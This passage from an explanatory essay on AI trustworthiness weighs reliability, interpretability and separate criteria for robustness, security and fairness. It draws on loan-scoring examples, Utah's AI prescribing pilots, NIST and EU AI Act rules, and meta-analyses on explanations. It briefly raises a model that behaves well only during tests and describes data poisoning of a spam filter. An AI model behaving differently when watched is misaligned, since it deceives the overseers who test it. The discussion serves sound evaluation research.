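The example is more damaging to a crude version of the reliability view, on which a good enough test score is sufficient for trust. Durán therefore sorts the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, where the face classifier did well. The second is how well the algorithm incorporates scientific knowledge and expertise, where it failed. The third is whether its outputs stand up to debate, further experiments and replication by others. He holds that the first two types are insufficient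 even together.

He illustrates the third type with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for drugs. The system had sound science built in, and it proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would make it dangerous for patients with poor immunity. BenevolentAI's researchers accepted limits on when to rely on the system's output.

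He also describes a neural network that predicted how likely patients with pneumonia were to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk. That was statistically accurate, because hospitals usually send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where more of them survive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma.

This case doesn't clearly favour explanation, though opponents of black boxes often cite it. Anyone able to run the network could enter the same patient with and without asthma and see that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The network also correctly predicted who would die given the usual care. The danger was in using it for a different question, on which nobody had tested it. The case does show that someone has to know enough about hospitals to think of comparing the risk with and without asthma.

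Durán admits that the theory includes no method for weighing the indicators or for deciding what to do when they conflict. This is a serious gap for anyone who has to decide whether to approve a system. For example, a regulator couldn't use the theory to reach a decision when validation results are excellent but the scientific community is divided.

### Whether running a model is enough

Max Shen, a machine-learning researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, makes the more radical argument in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while the ability to run a model at will is both. He treats an AI system as a tool, a function that always gives the same output for the same input, counting any random numbers the model uses as part of the input. A tool has no motives, so trusting it requires only being able to predict its behaviour.

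He takes the idea of a contract from Jacovi and colleagues and gives it a mathematical form. Slightly simplified, a trust contract is

*C* = (*D*, {*T*₁, *T*₂, …}, *S*)

Here *D* is the distribution of cases on which someone will rely on the model. Each task *T* is a measure of the model's behaviour that a computer can calculate by running the model on data. *S* turns the results into 1 for success or 0 for failure. For a bank, *D* might be next year's applicants, *T*₁ the share of approved borrowers who default, and *T*₂ the gap in approval rates between two groups. *S* would equal 1 if both came in under limits that the bank had set. The model's trustworthiness score is then

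Pr(*S* = 1 | *B*)

This is the probability a person assigns to the model fulfilling the contract, given the evidence *B*. Because it depends on that person's evidence, it is closer to the amount of trust the evidence supports than to the model's actual fitness.

The evidence takes the form of behaviour certificates, Shen's term for a piece of evidence paired with a conclusion about the model's behaviour. Some certificates are based on the model's design. If developers trained an image classifier on rotated copies of its photographs, it will probably give similar answers when a photograph is rotated. Others are based on running the finished model on new data or tasks. Shen proposes grading certificates out of five for correctness, relevance to the contract and understandability. A mathematical proof might earn a five for correctness but only a one or two for relevance. Developers of early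 medical models often fell short on correctness by taking good results on one hospital's patients as evidence that a model would work at another.

He then ranks the kinds of access that a person can have to a model.

| Level | Access | Questions the person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't know that the model exists | None |
| 1 | Knows about it but can run it only to a limited extent | What goes in, and what comes out? |
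| 2 | Can run it at will but cannot see inside | How does it perform on any task and any data? |
| 3 | Can run it at will and see inside | What has it learned, and how does it decide? |

According to the argument for sufficiency, people can judge whether a model will fulfil a contract if they can run it on any task and any data. Level 2 lets them do that, so level 3 is unnecessary.

Shen correctly says that this follows from his definitions. The problem is that he defines every task as something a computer can calculate by running the model, so a contract can't include anything that only the inside of the model could reveal, even if someone cares about it. CK, the Austrian woman, wanted to know why a company had judged her not creditworthy, but the framework can't include her demand until someone rewrites it as a measure of behaviour.

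Much can be rewritten that way. For example, you can test whether the wolf classifier relies on snow by pasting snow into the background of husky photos. Shen accepts that ethical principles are harder to express as measurements, and thinks researchers should work on that difficulty instead of turning to interpretability. This may be a good research programme, but the proof rests on the assumption that it will succeed.

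People who can run a model on any data may also lack the right data. The bank cannot test its model on next year's applicants until they apply. Shen distinguishes cases where people can measure the model's behaviour on the contract directly from cases where they have to infer it from substitutes. He says seeing inside the model can help a lot in the second kind of case. It takes less data, helps people who can't yet say exactly what they want from the model, and is especially good at finding faults. If an explanation shows that a classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, you can predict that it will fail on sauce without a spoon before collecting any photographs to test this.

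Amodei fears a model that behaves well only during tests, which is a hard case of the same kind. If the same input always gives the same output, the model can misbehave in use only when its inputs differ from those in the test. A tester who could reproduce the real inputs would see the real behaviour, but a language model that works on its own for hours has a lot of input to reproduce.

Shen has no comparable proof that running the model is necessary. He grants that inspecting it can be enough when the model and the contract are both simple, and he limits his claim to "many real problems", which is weaker than the paper's subtitle. He argues mostly by analogy. Software engineers test complicated programs as well as reading them, and doctors want trials of a drug however good the theory behind it. These are strong reasons not to rely on inspection alone. He also uses Rice's theorem to argue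 that some questions about programs can be answered only by running them. But the theorem rules out any general procedure for answering such questions about every program, including procedures that run the program.

Taken literally, the necessity claim would also exclude most people affected by AI. A patient can't run her hospital's model at will, so she has to rely on certificates from someone else. Shen treats this as a separate problem of trust between people, and considers regulation and openness about engineering practices crucial to solving it.

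### From a justified belief to a decision

A doctor with a perfectly reliable diagnosis still has to decide what to do. Durán and Jongsma make this point themselves, using the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that a justified belief in an algorithm's result is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient.

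Véliz and colleagues accept the distinction but doubt that medicine can keep its two sides separate. A diagnostic algorithm may be based on assumptions about what counts as a normal body. One that recommends chemotherapy may be based on an assumption about how to weigh pain against a longer life, and if neither doctor nor patient can find out what that assumption is, the patient's consent isn't properly informed.

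In their original article, Durán and Jongsma suggest that a system should rank suitable treatments and list their risks, so that doctor and patient can discuss them. That would help, though the ranking might still favour longer life over comfort. Developers could partly address this by disclosing what they built the system to maximise, which would not require interpreting the network. Values that the model had learned from past doctors' decisions would be harder to disclose, because the developers might not know about them.

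Véliz and colleagues also object that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. They imagine one that correctly rates cancers as more serious in a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may lead to unnecessary surgery. Nobody would notice, because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks just like one whom the operation saved. They think only randomised trials, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, could reveal the problem.

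A system can also be reliable in one setting but not in another. Durán discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement.

These are good objections to the list of indicators, but they don't help the case for explanation much. A randomised trial is a test of behaviour, and researchers can run one without understanding the algorithm. The factory case is a reason for better tests, repeated over time. Still, an explanation that showed that the postcode raised the score could have prompted someone to ask about the factory much sooner.

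In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that they never meant their list of indicators to be complete and that others may add to it. They concede much of the objection that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust. They say that the indicators provide trust in degrees, and that doctors must also be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to recognise harm. They also agree that the place of black boxes in treatment decisions is still an open question. They don't resolve an apparent inconsistency that Véliz and colleagues had found in the original article, which says that reliabilism doesn't require transparency but also says, in one sentence, that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing a black box's reliability.

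### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is now testing something close to the reliability view on patients. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for acne. The state set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the system scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels.

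Oversight loosens in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 400 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. HealthDay describes monthly checks of at least 10% of prescriptions, while KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes weekly ones. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, the company must tell the state how often the system agrees with the reviewing physicians and report any harm to a patient within 24 hours.

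None of these conditions requires anyone to understand how the system chooses a cream. The physicians monitor it less as its record grows, and Ferrario and Loi use "trust" to mean reliance with little monitoring.

A record of this length can't rule out rare serious mistakes. If a system makes a serious mistake in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. So 100 prescriptions without a serious mistake are still compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, and 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. A mistake that happens once in 1,000 patients has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. This assumes that the reviewing physicians catch every mistake.

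This may be enough for acne creams, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and the pilot excludes pills, severe acne and pregnant patients. The same 500 cases would be a poor basis for letting a system prescribe chemotherapy.

The company also tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, its chief medical adviser told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the system agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests. But agreement with doctors is an imperfect measure of reliability, because it would miss any mistake the doctors share, such as routinely treating skin that would have cleared up by itself. The company also reports patients' outcomes to the state, but these won't reveal unnecessary treatment unless someone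 compares them with the outcomes of similar patients who didn't get the cream.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions, shows why a test's relevance matters. Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, but renewing a diabetic's tablets is a different task. The pilot does include a more relevant test, in which physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication. Physicians also worried that people with addictions might manipulate the system to get drugs, and good results with honest patients are little evidence that it would resist manipulation.

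According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board complained that nobody had consulted it. The state kept the programme but dropped two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chose now oversees the prescription reviews, so the record no longer depends only on what the company reports about itself.

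## The case for separate criteria of robustness, security and fairness

Success with honest patients doesn't show that Utah's prescription-renewal system could resist dishonest ones. People who favour separate criteria think this is normal, because trustworthiness consists of several properties and evidence for one is usually weak evidence for the others. They conclude that robustness, security and fairness each need their own evidence, however good the explanations and accuracy figures look.

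The separate-criteria view overlaps with the case for tested reliability. Shen's trust contracts can include a limit on the gap in approval rates between groups, and a reliabilist can also add tests for attacks. But a reliabilist who adds these tests has accepted that a good record on one task doesn't carry over to another, which is most of what the separate-criteria view claims. The two sides can still disagree about whether explanation is a separate criterion or only helps in meeting the others.

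### A fully explained loan score

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 2*a* + *b* + 2*c*

Here *a* is the applicant's repayment record, *b* is her time in her current job and *c* is her stated income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The bank approves anyone who scores 3 or more. An applicant with values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8, so the bank refuses her.

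The bank can explain this refusal completely by telling the applicant which factors counted, how much each one counted and how far she fell short. This explanation has perfect fidelity because the formula it describes is the whole model.

The decision is still fragile. Raising every feature by δ raises the score by 2δ + δ + 2δ = 5δ. She is 0.2 short, so raising every feature by 0.2 ÷ 5 = 0.04 turns the refusal into an approval. Overstating *c* alone by 0.1 does the same. If the income scale runs from €0 to €100,000, she would get the loan by claiming €60,000 instead of €50,000.

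The formula may also treat groups very differently. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 60 pass in one group and 30 in the other. The disparate impact ratio is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5, far below four-fifths. If the bank uses the same formula in another city, where 45 of every 100 applicants in each group pass, the ratio is 1. Nobody could work out either ratio from the formula alone, because it also depends on who applies.

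Anyone who has the formula and the applicant's data can calculate her margin. Calculating the ratio requires data on everyone who applies, including which group each person belongs to. That information is about the applicants, so no explanation of the model contains it.

Any cut-off on a continuous score leaves some applicants just below it, so one applicant's small margin is not a defect in itself. The bank should worry if many refused applicants are that close to the cut-off and could easily misstate their details. To find out how many are close, it needs data on the whole population. How easily they could misstate their details depends on whether the bank asks for payslips, which is a security matter that the formula does not include.

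An advocate of interpretable models, such as Rudin, can reply that legibility made the first weakness easy to find, since it took only one division. With a black box, the bank would have had to search for altered applications that get through, and failing to find any wouldn't have shown that there were none. Legibility also helps with the second weakness once the bank has found it from the approval rates. If the group with the lower rate mostly loses points on *b*, the bank can see how much of the gap comes from counting time in the current job and check whether it needs to count that time.

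This is a good reason to prefer readable models, and it fits how organisations use explanations in practice. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations. Most used explanations internally, mainly so that their engineers could check models for mistakes. Readability makes a weakness easier to find, but someone still has to look for it. A bank that publishes its formula but never does the division has explained its model fully and still doesn't know how fragile its decisions are. And discovering the gap in approval rates didn't depend on the model being readable.

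Sometimes people can tell that an algorithm is unfair once they learn how it works. Students in England protested in 2020 when they learned that an algorithm had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. They distrusted the algorithm because they understood it, which Jacovi and colleagues would call warranted distrust. Newman concludes that explainability may be necessary for trust but is unlikely to be sufficient. She also wants testing, independent audits and rules on liability, because people who can see that a process is unfair usually have no power to change it.

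### Different summaries of one function

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give the argument a general form. A statistician with a million incomes to describe might calculate the mean, which reduces them to one number. The mean answers some questions but not others, such as how unequal the incomes are, and nobody thinks this makes it a bad statistic.

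A trained model is also too large to take in whole. Mathematically it is a function *f* that assigns an output to every possible input. Bordt and colleagues define a statistic of a function as a rule *F* that produces a short list of numbers from three things:

*F*(*f*, *D*, *x*)

where *D* is a distribution of cases and *x* is one particular case. LIME's coefficients are a statistic in this sense. So are a model's error rate, its disparate impact ratio and the distance from a case to the nearest one that gets a different answer. Some of these ignore one of the three ingredients. In the loan example, the applicant's margin uses *f* and *x*, while the approval ratio uses *f* and *D*.

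On this account an explanation is a summary of the function, like any other statistic, and people should ask which question it answers. Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an "interpretation" if it captures an intuitive idea and the connection between the two is clear. Error rates have one, because a low error rate means that the model will probably label a new case correctly. Fairness and robustness measures usually do as well. In their view most feature attributions don't, because methods for finding the "important" features give very different results and so can't all be measuring the same thing.

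Bordt and colleagues conclude that when a measure of some property already exists, people should use it rather than infer the property from a general-purpose explanation. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender approves two groups at different rates should calculate the rates. Explanations might then help the auditor find out why the rates differ. They also doubt that any single statistic could capture an idea as broad as "trust", though Ribeiro and colleagues hoped LIME would help people decide what to trust.

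They apply the same reasoning to interpretable models. One common kind adds up a separate curve for each feature (the loan formula is a simple case, with straight lines as the curves). A reader can see how the prediction would change if a feature changed, but can't see whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group when used. They do credit interpretable models with the advantage that it is often fairly clear which questions a reader can answer from them.

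They extend the argument to research on the internals of neural networks. Patterns in a network's activity are also statistics of the network, so the same question would apply to the scan Amodei hopes for. If the scan indicated a tendency to lie, someone would need evidence that the pattern it detected was a tendency to lie.

Classifying all these things as statistics doesn't rule out that one could replace another. Variance and standard deviation are different statistics, but you can calculate either from the other. Similarly, some explanations can also measure robustness, at least for one person. In the loan example, "You would have got the loan with 0.1 more on the income scale" is the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice thought might be enough for CK, and it is also the smallest change to a single feature that reverses the decision. Bordt and colleagues count explanations of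 this kind among the few that have a clear interpretation.

The argument is also narrower for interpretable models than for post-hoc explanations. A post-hoc explanation discards most of *f*, so many properties cannot be recovered from it. The loan formula is *f* itself, so anyone who also has a representative sample of applicants and a record of their groups can calculate any of these statistics. Against interpretable models, only the point about population data remains, and it seems hard to dispute.

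Security fits this account poorly because much of it depends on things outside the function, such as who can alter the training data and who can get into the bank's servers. Choraś, Pawlicki and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning*, made an early case for treating security as a separate criterion. They argued that a low error rate isn't enough to justify using a system in a critical field, and that security, explainability and fairness are also crucial. They added that many outstanding results depend on data that researchers carefully prepared in the laboratory.

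One attack in their survey shows how an explanation can be accurate while the system is compromised. The spam filter SpamBayes learns from labelled messages how strongly each word suggests spam. An attacker sends junk mail full of words common in ordinary correspondence, and when the filter retrains on that mail, those words count against legitimate messages. An attacker who controls 1% of the retraining data can make the filter useless. By choosing words likely to appear in one particular message, such as a rival company's bid, the attacker can get that message filtered as spam 90% of the time.

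If the recipient found the bid and asked why the filter had blocked it, an accurate explanation would list the words with high spam scores. She might wonder why an ordinary company's name was among them, but she couldn't learn from the explanation that an attacker had caused those scores, because the filter's current scores contain no record of their origin.

Choraś and colleagues review the three fields one after another and say little about how they interact. They establish that each field has serious problems of its own, which supports separate criteria but does not show how to combine them.

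### Official lists

In 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, each published a list of what makes AI trustworthy. NIST published its own in 2023. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024) compared the three lists in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* and found that they agree on accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and transparency.

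The three bodies' lists group these properties differently and have different numbers of headings. The European group treats security as part of technical robustness, and explainability as part of transparency. The OECD puts privacy and fairness together under human-centred values. The bodies therefore agree more on which properties matter than on which should count as a single criterion.

NIST's list comes from a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), gives seven characteristics. A trustworthy system is

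- valid and reliable, which means that it does its intended job consistently (NIST includes robustness here);
- safe, so that it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient against attacks such as adversarial examples, data poisoning and theft of the model, and against unexpected events;
- accountable and transparent, with information about the system available to the people who deal with it;
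- explainable and interpretable, so that people can learn how it works and what its outputs mean for their purposes;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for its other characteristics. The loan example shows why this base is necessary. If a bank approved every applicant, its rule would be easy to explain, its disparate impact ratio would be 1, and no false statement of income could change a decision. But the rule would fail to screen out any applicant who was going to default.

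According to NIST, a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but it is difficult to find out whether an opaque system has those qualities, especially as the system changes. This partly supports defenders of explanation, because people often need information about a system to get evidence that it is fair, even though the information may not be evidence itself. But NIST uses "transparency" to mean much more than reasons for outputs, including the training data, the design decisions and who decided to deploy the system.

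NIST also treats fairness as more than equal rates. It points out that a system whose predictions are somewhat balanced across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. If the bank's online form didn't work with a screen reader, the ratio could still be 1, because it would count only the people who managed to apply.

In the agency's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2), Vassilev and colleagues add that these characteristics can conflict. Systems built for accuracy alone tend to be less robust and less fair, while systems built for robustness may be less accurate and treat groups less equally. The report also mentions trade-offs between explainability and robustness and between privacy and fairness. It may be impossible to maximise all these characteristics at once. The report takes these trade-offs from other researchers' work, and their size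 has to be measured.

Vassilev and colleagues suggest comparing systems by Pareto optimality, which means discarding any option that another beats on one property without doing worse on the rest. Suppose model A is right about 90% of ordinary cases and 40% of attacked ones, model B about 85% and 60%, and model C about 84% and 55%. Model C is discarded because B does better on both. The method can't decide between A and B, and Vassilev and colleagues say that in most cases there is no mathematically best trade-off. They want researchers to measure how each new defence against attacks affects all the properties together, which is more work than testing robustness alone but would reveal any loss elsewhere.

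### Separate duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has written separate criteria into law. Its AI Act, published in 2024, places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, so the loan score would probably be one. Four articles of the Act divide up the properties:

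- Article 10 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take measures against them.
- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, here the bank, to interpret its outputs and use them properly.
- Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It covers data poisoning and adversarial examples.
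- Article 86 entitles a person to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

A provider could give the bank the whole loan formula, and the bank could explain every refusal, without either doing anything to meet Article 15. The duty on bias in Article 10 governs how the provider handles data. It doesn't set a minimum ratio of approval rates, so a ratio of 0.5 wouldn't by itself breach it, although other laws against discrimination might apply.

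To calculate that ratio, the bank has to know which group each applicant belongs to, and European data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 extended this to providers and deployers of AI systems generally, as long as the processing is strictly necessary. Without this data, the bank can't discover the gap in the loan example, however well it understands its formula.

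The same amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July, days before those duties were due to begin. Articles 10, 13 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though stricter rules cover systems for public authorities. A private lender that started using the loan score in November 2027 and never changed it might never have to meet the new requirements.

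It is less clear whether the right to an explanation, set out in Article 86, applies yet. Article 113 of the amended Act sets the dates and doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, which suggests that the right has applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed, so a bank could argue that nobody can use the right yet. If that argument fails, Europeans will have had a right to explanations for 16 months before anyone has to meet the Act's requirements on bias, robustness and cybersecurity.

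The Act also leaves open how much robustness is "appropriate". Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail, and the law presumes that a company that follows them complies. These standards are late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

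### No verdict from a list

Standards may eventually define what counts as enough on each criterion, but a critic can object that a long list of results still doesn't determine which model to use. Someone comparing two models by error rate alone can pick the one with the lower rate, but with seven results for each, she may find that one model is more secure and the other fairer.

Pareto comparison helps less as the number of criteria grows. If ten models have unrelated scores on different criteria, and we discard every model that some other model beats on all of them, about three models survive on average with two criteria and more than nine with seven. Real scores are related. Fewer models survive if good developers do well on everything, but trade-offs of the kind that Vassilev and colleagues describe increase the number.

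According to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, analysis can reveal trade-offs between criteria but cannot settle them, because the answer depends on the values at stake in a particular setting. The framework leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. Organisations can combine the results into a single trust score, but someone then has to choose the weights, which requires the same judgement and makes it less visible.

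One way to reach a verdict is to set a minimum for each criterion and reject any system that misses one. NIST encourages this when it calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and the AI Act works roughly this way, since good documentation doesn't excuse poor cybersecurity. A bank that had set its minimum ratio at 0.8 would stop using the loan score until it had investigated the gap, no matter how clear the formula was. Minimums are less useful for choosing between two systems that both pass. They also have to vary with the use, since the characteristics rarely all apply in one setting, as NIST accepts. Jacovi and colleagues' advice to name the contract helps in setting them. A clinic that uses AI to choose acne creams and a bank that uses it to refuse loans rely on it for different things, so they need different minimums.

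The objection also applies to the reliability view, because Durán's theory has no method for weighing its indicators. Using a single criterion avoids this problem only by ignoring the other criteria. The loan officer who looks only at the explanation gets a clear answer, but it is the same answer whether the ratio is 0.5 or 1.

The choice of what goes on the list can also be political. NIST is revising its framework, partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction doesn't name the fairness characteristic, but the framework's account of fairness begins with concerns for equality and equity, so the revision could change what American organisations test for when they assess fairness.

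## Do explanations help people know when to rely on a system?

People who base trust on explanation expect a loan officer who sees the reasons for a score to follow the score when the reasons are good and overrule it when they are bad. Defenders of tested reliability doubt that seeing the reasons helps her much. Ferrario and Loi's argument about doctors and diagnostic systems also depends on whether explanations help people make this judgment. Researchers have tested this by comparing the decisions of people who receive only an AI system's advice with those of people who receive the same advice with explanations.

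### More trust and better judgement

Suppose the officer has to say whether each of 100 applicants will repay, and an AI system advises her correctly on 80 of them. There are only two possible answers, so whenever she rejects wrong advice she gets the case right. If she follows a share *a* of the right advice and a share *b* of the wrong advice, the number of cases she gets right is

80*a* + 20(1 − *b*)

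| Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Cases she gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 56 + 6 = 62 |
| 90% | 90% | 72 + 2 = 74 |
| 90% | 40% | 72 + 12 = 84 |

If explanations lead her to follow 90% of all advice instead of 70%, her score rises by 12, but she is no better at telling good advice from bad. She could have scored 80 by following all the advice without reading any explanations. An experimenter who measured only her trust, or only her score, would have counted the explanations as a success. She would do better than the system alone if she followed 90% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, which is much closer to appropriate reliance.

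To get more than the system's 80 cases right, she has to be more than four times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice. If the system is right in 95 of 100 cases, she has to be more than 19 times as likely. An officer who overruled a tenth of that system's right advice would do worse than the system alone, even if she caught all its mistakes. So the more accurate the system is, the better an explanation has to help people tell right advice from wrong if they are to outperform it.

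Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this problem in experiments cited in favour of explanations. They list eight in which explained advice made people more accurate, but the system alone would have done better still in all of them. In one experiment, people who had to spot deceptive hotel reviews got 51.1% right by themselves and 74.6% with help, while the system got 87.0%. You would expect results like these if explanations simply made people more likely to follow a system that was better than they were.

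### Two meta-analyses

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 90 studies, selected from 1,305 search results covering 2017 to 2024. It found a correlation of between 0.19 and 0.20 between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust in them, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Atf and Lewis call this correlation moderate in their abstract but mostly weak in their results section, which fits the scale they use, where 0.1 to 0.3 is weak. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

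The studies' results also varied widely. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

Most of the studies measured trust with questionnaires. A user who reports more trust after seeing explanations may have started to follow all advice more often, or only correct advice, and a questionnaire can't distinguish the two. Even a much stronger correlation would therefore not show whether explanations produce warranted trust.

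Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled results on how many decisions people got right. His 27 articles contain 33 studies, all of them on classification tasks, such as deciding whether a borrower will repay or whether a mushroom is edible. He made two comparisons:

- Across about 4,600 participants, people with explained advice outperformed people with no advice by 0.52 standard deviations. That would move an average participant up to about the 70th percentile of the people without advice.
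- Across about 7,700 participants, people with explained advice outperformed people with unexplained advice by only 0.09 standard deviations, which would move an average participant to about the 54th percentile.

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice. The extra 0.09 may also be too high, because the weaker studies reported larger gains. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether the researchers had assigned people to groups properly and reported all their results. Explanations added 0.28 in the studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, where the gain was not statistically significant.

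*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier study with a similar result, but it covered only nine articles. The researchers found that explanations added a non-significant 0.07 on average. They estimated that the true effect in a new setting would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, so explanations could help a lot in some settings and do substantial harm in others.

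The type of explanation doesn't seem to account for the difference. In Haag's data, feature attributions added 0.11, explanations by similar examples added 0.07, and explanations of what change to the input would have reversed the output had no measurable effect (−0.02), but these three results do not differ significantly. The last result doesn't count against giving such explanations to people like CK, who need them to contest a decision rather than to make one.

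### Explanations that made wrong advice more convincing

Bansal and colleagues designed an experiment in which always following the AI system would not be the best strategy. They gave 1,626 people one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. They picked cases on which the system was about as accurate as people working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions). Participants who judged reviews earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which nobody could do by copying the system.

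Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the system. (Ribeiro, one of the researchers, had helped invent LIME.) For the logic questions, no automated method could produce a reasonable explanation at the time, so the researchers supplied short arguments for both right and wrong answers. Language models can now write such arguments for almost any answer.

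On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, people who saw the system's recommendation and confidence got 89%, and people who also saw highlighted words as an explanation got 88%. On all the tasks, people with advice were more accurate than either people or the system alone, and adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy when the system was right and reduced it when the system was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In terms of the loan example, explanations raised both *a* and *b*.

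The book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong about one, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than people who saw only the system's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the system's mistakes there were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small overall benefit from explanations. It could reliably detect only gains of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is about two percentage points on the beer reviews.

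Rudin could object that LIME's highlights are post-hoc explanations, which she rejects. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the kind of model she recommends. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the selling prices of New York apartments. Everyone got the same predictions from a simple linear formula. Some participants could see the formula, with either two or eight features, and others could not.

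People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an eight-feature black box did. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed the model more closely.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high, because the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people with the black box did, the opposite of what you would expect. The researchers found the same result with 750 new participants when they scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

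Two further experiments suggest that this happens because people busy reading a formula overlook unusual features of the case. When participants had to estimate the prices before they saw the model, those with the visible formula became better at correcting the model's mistakes. When a note on the screen pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the gap between the formula and the black box almost disappeared.

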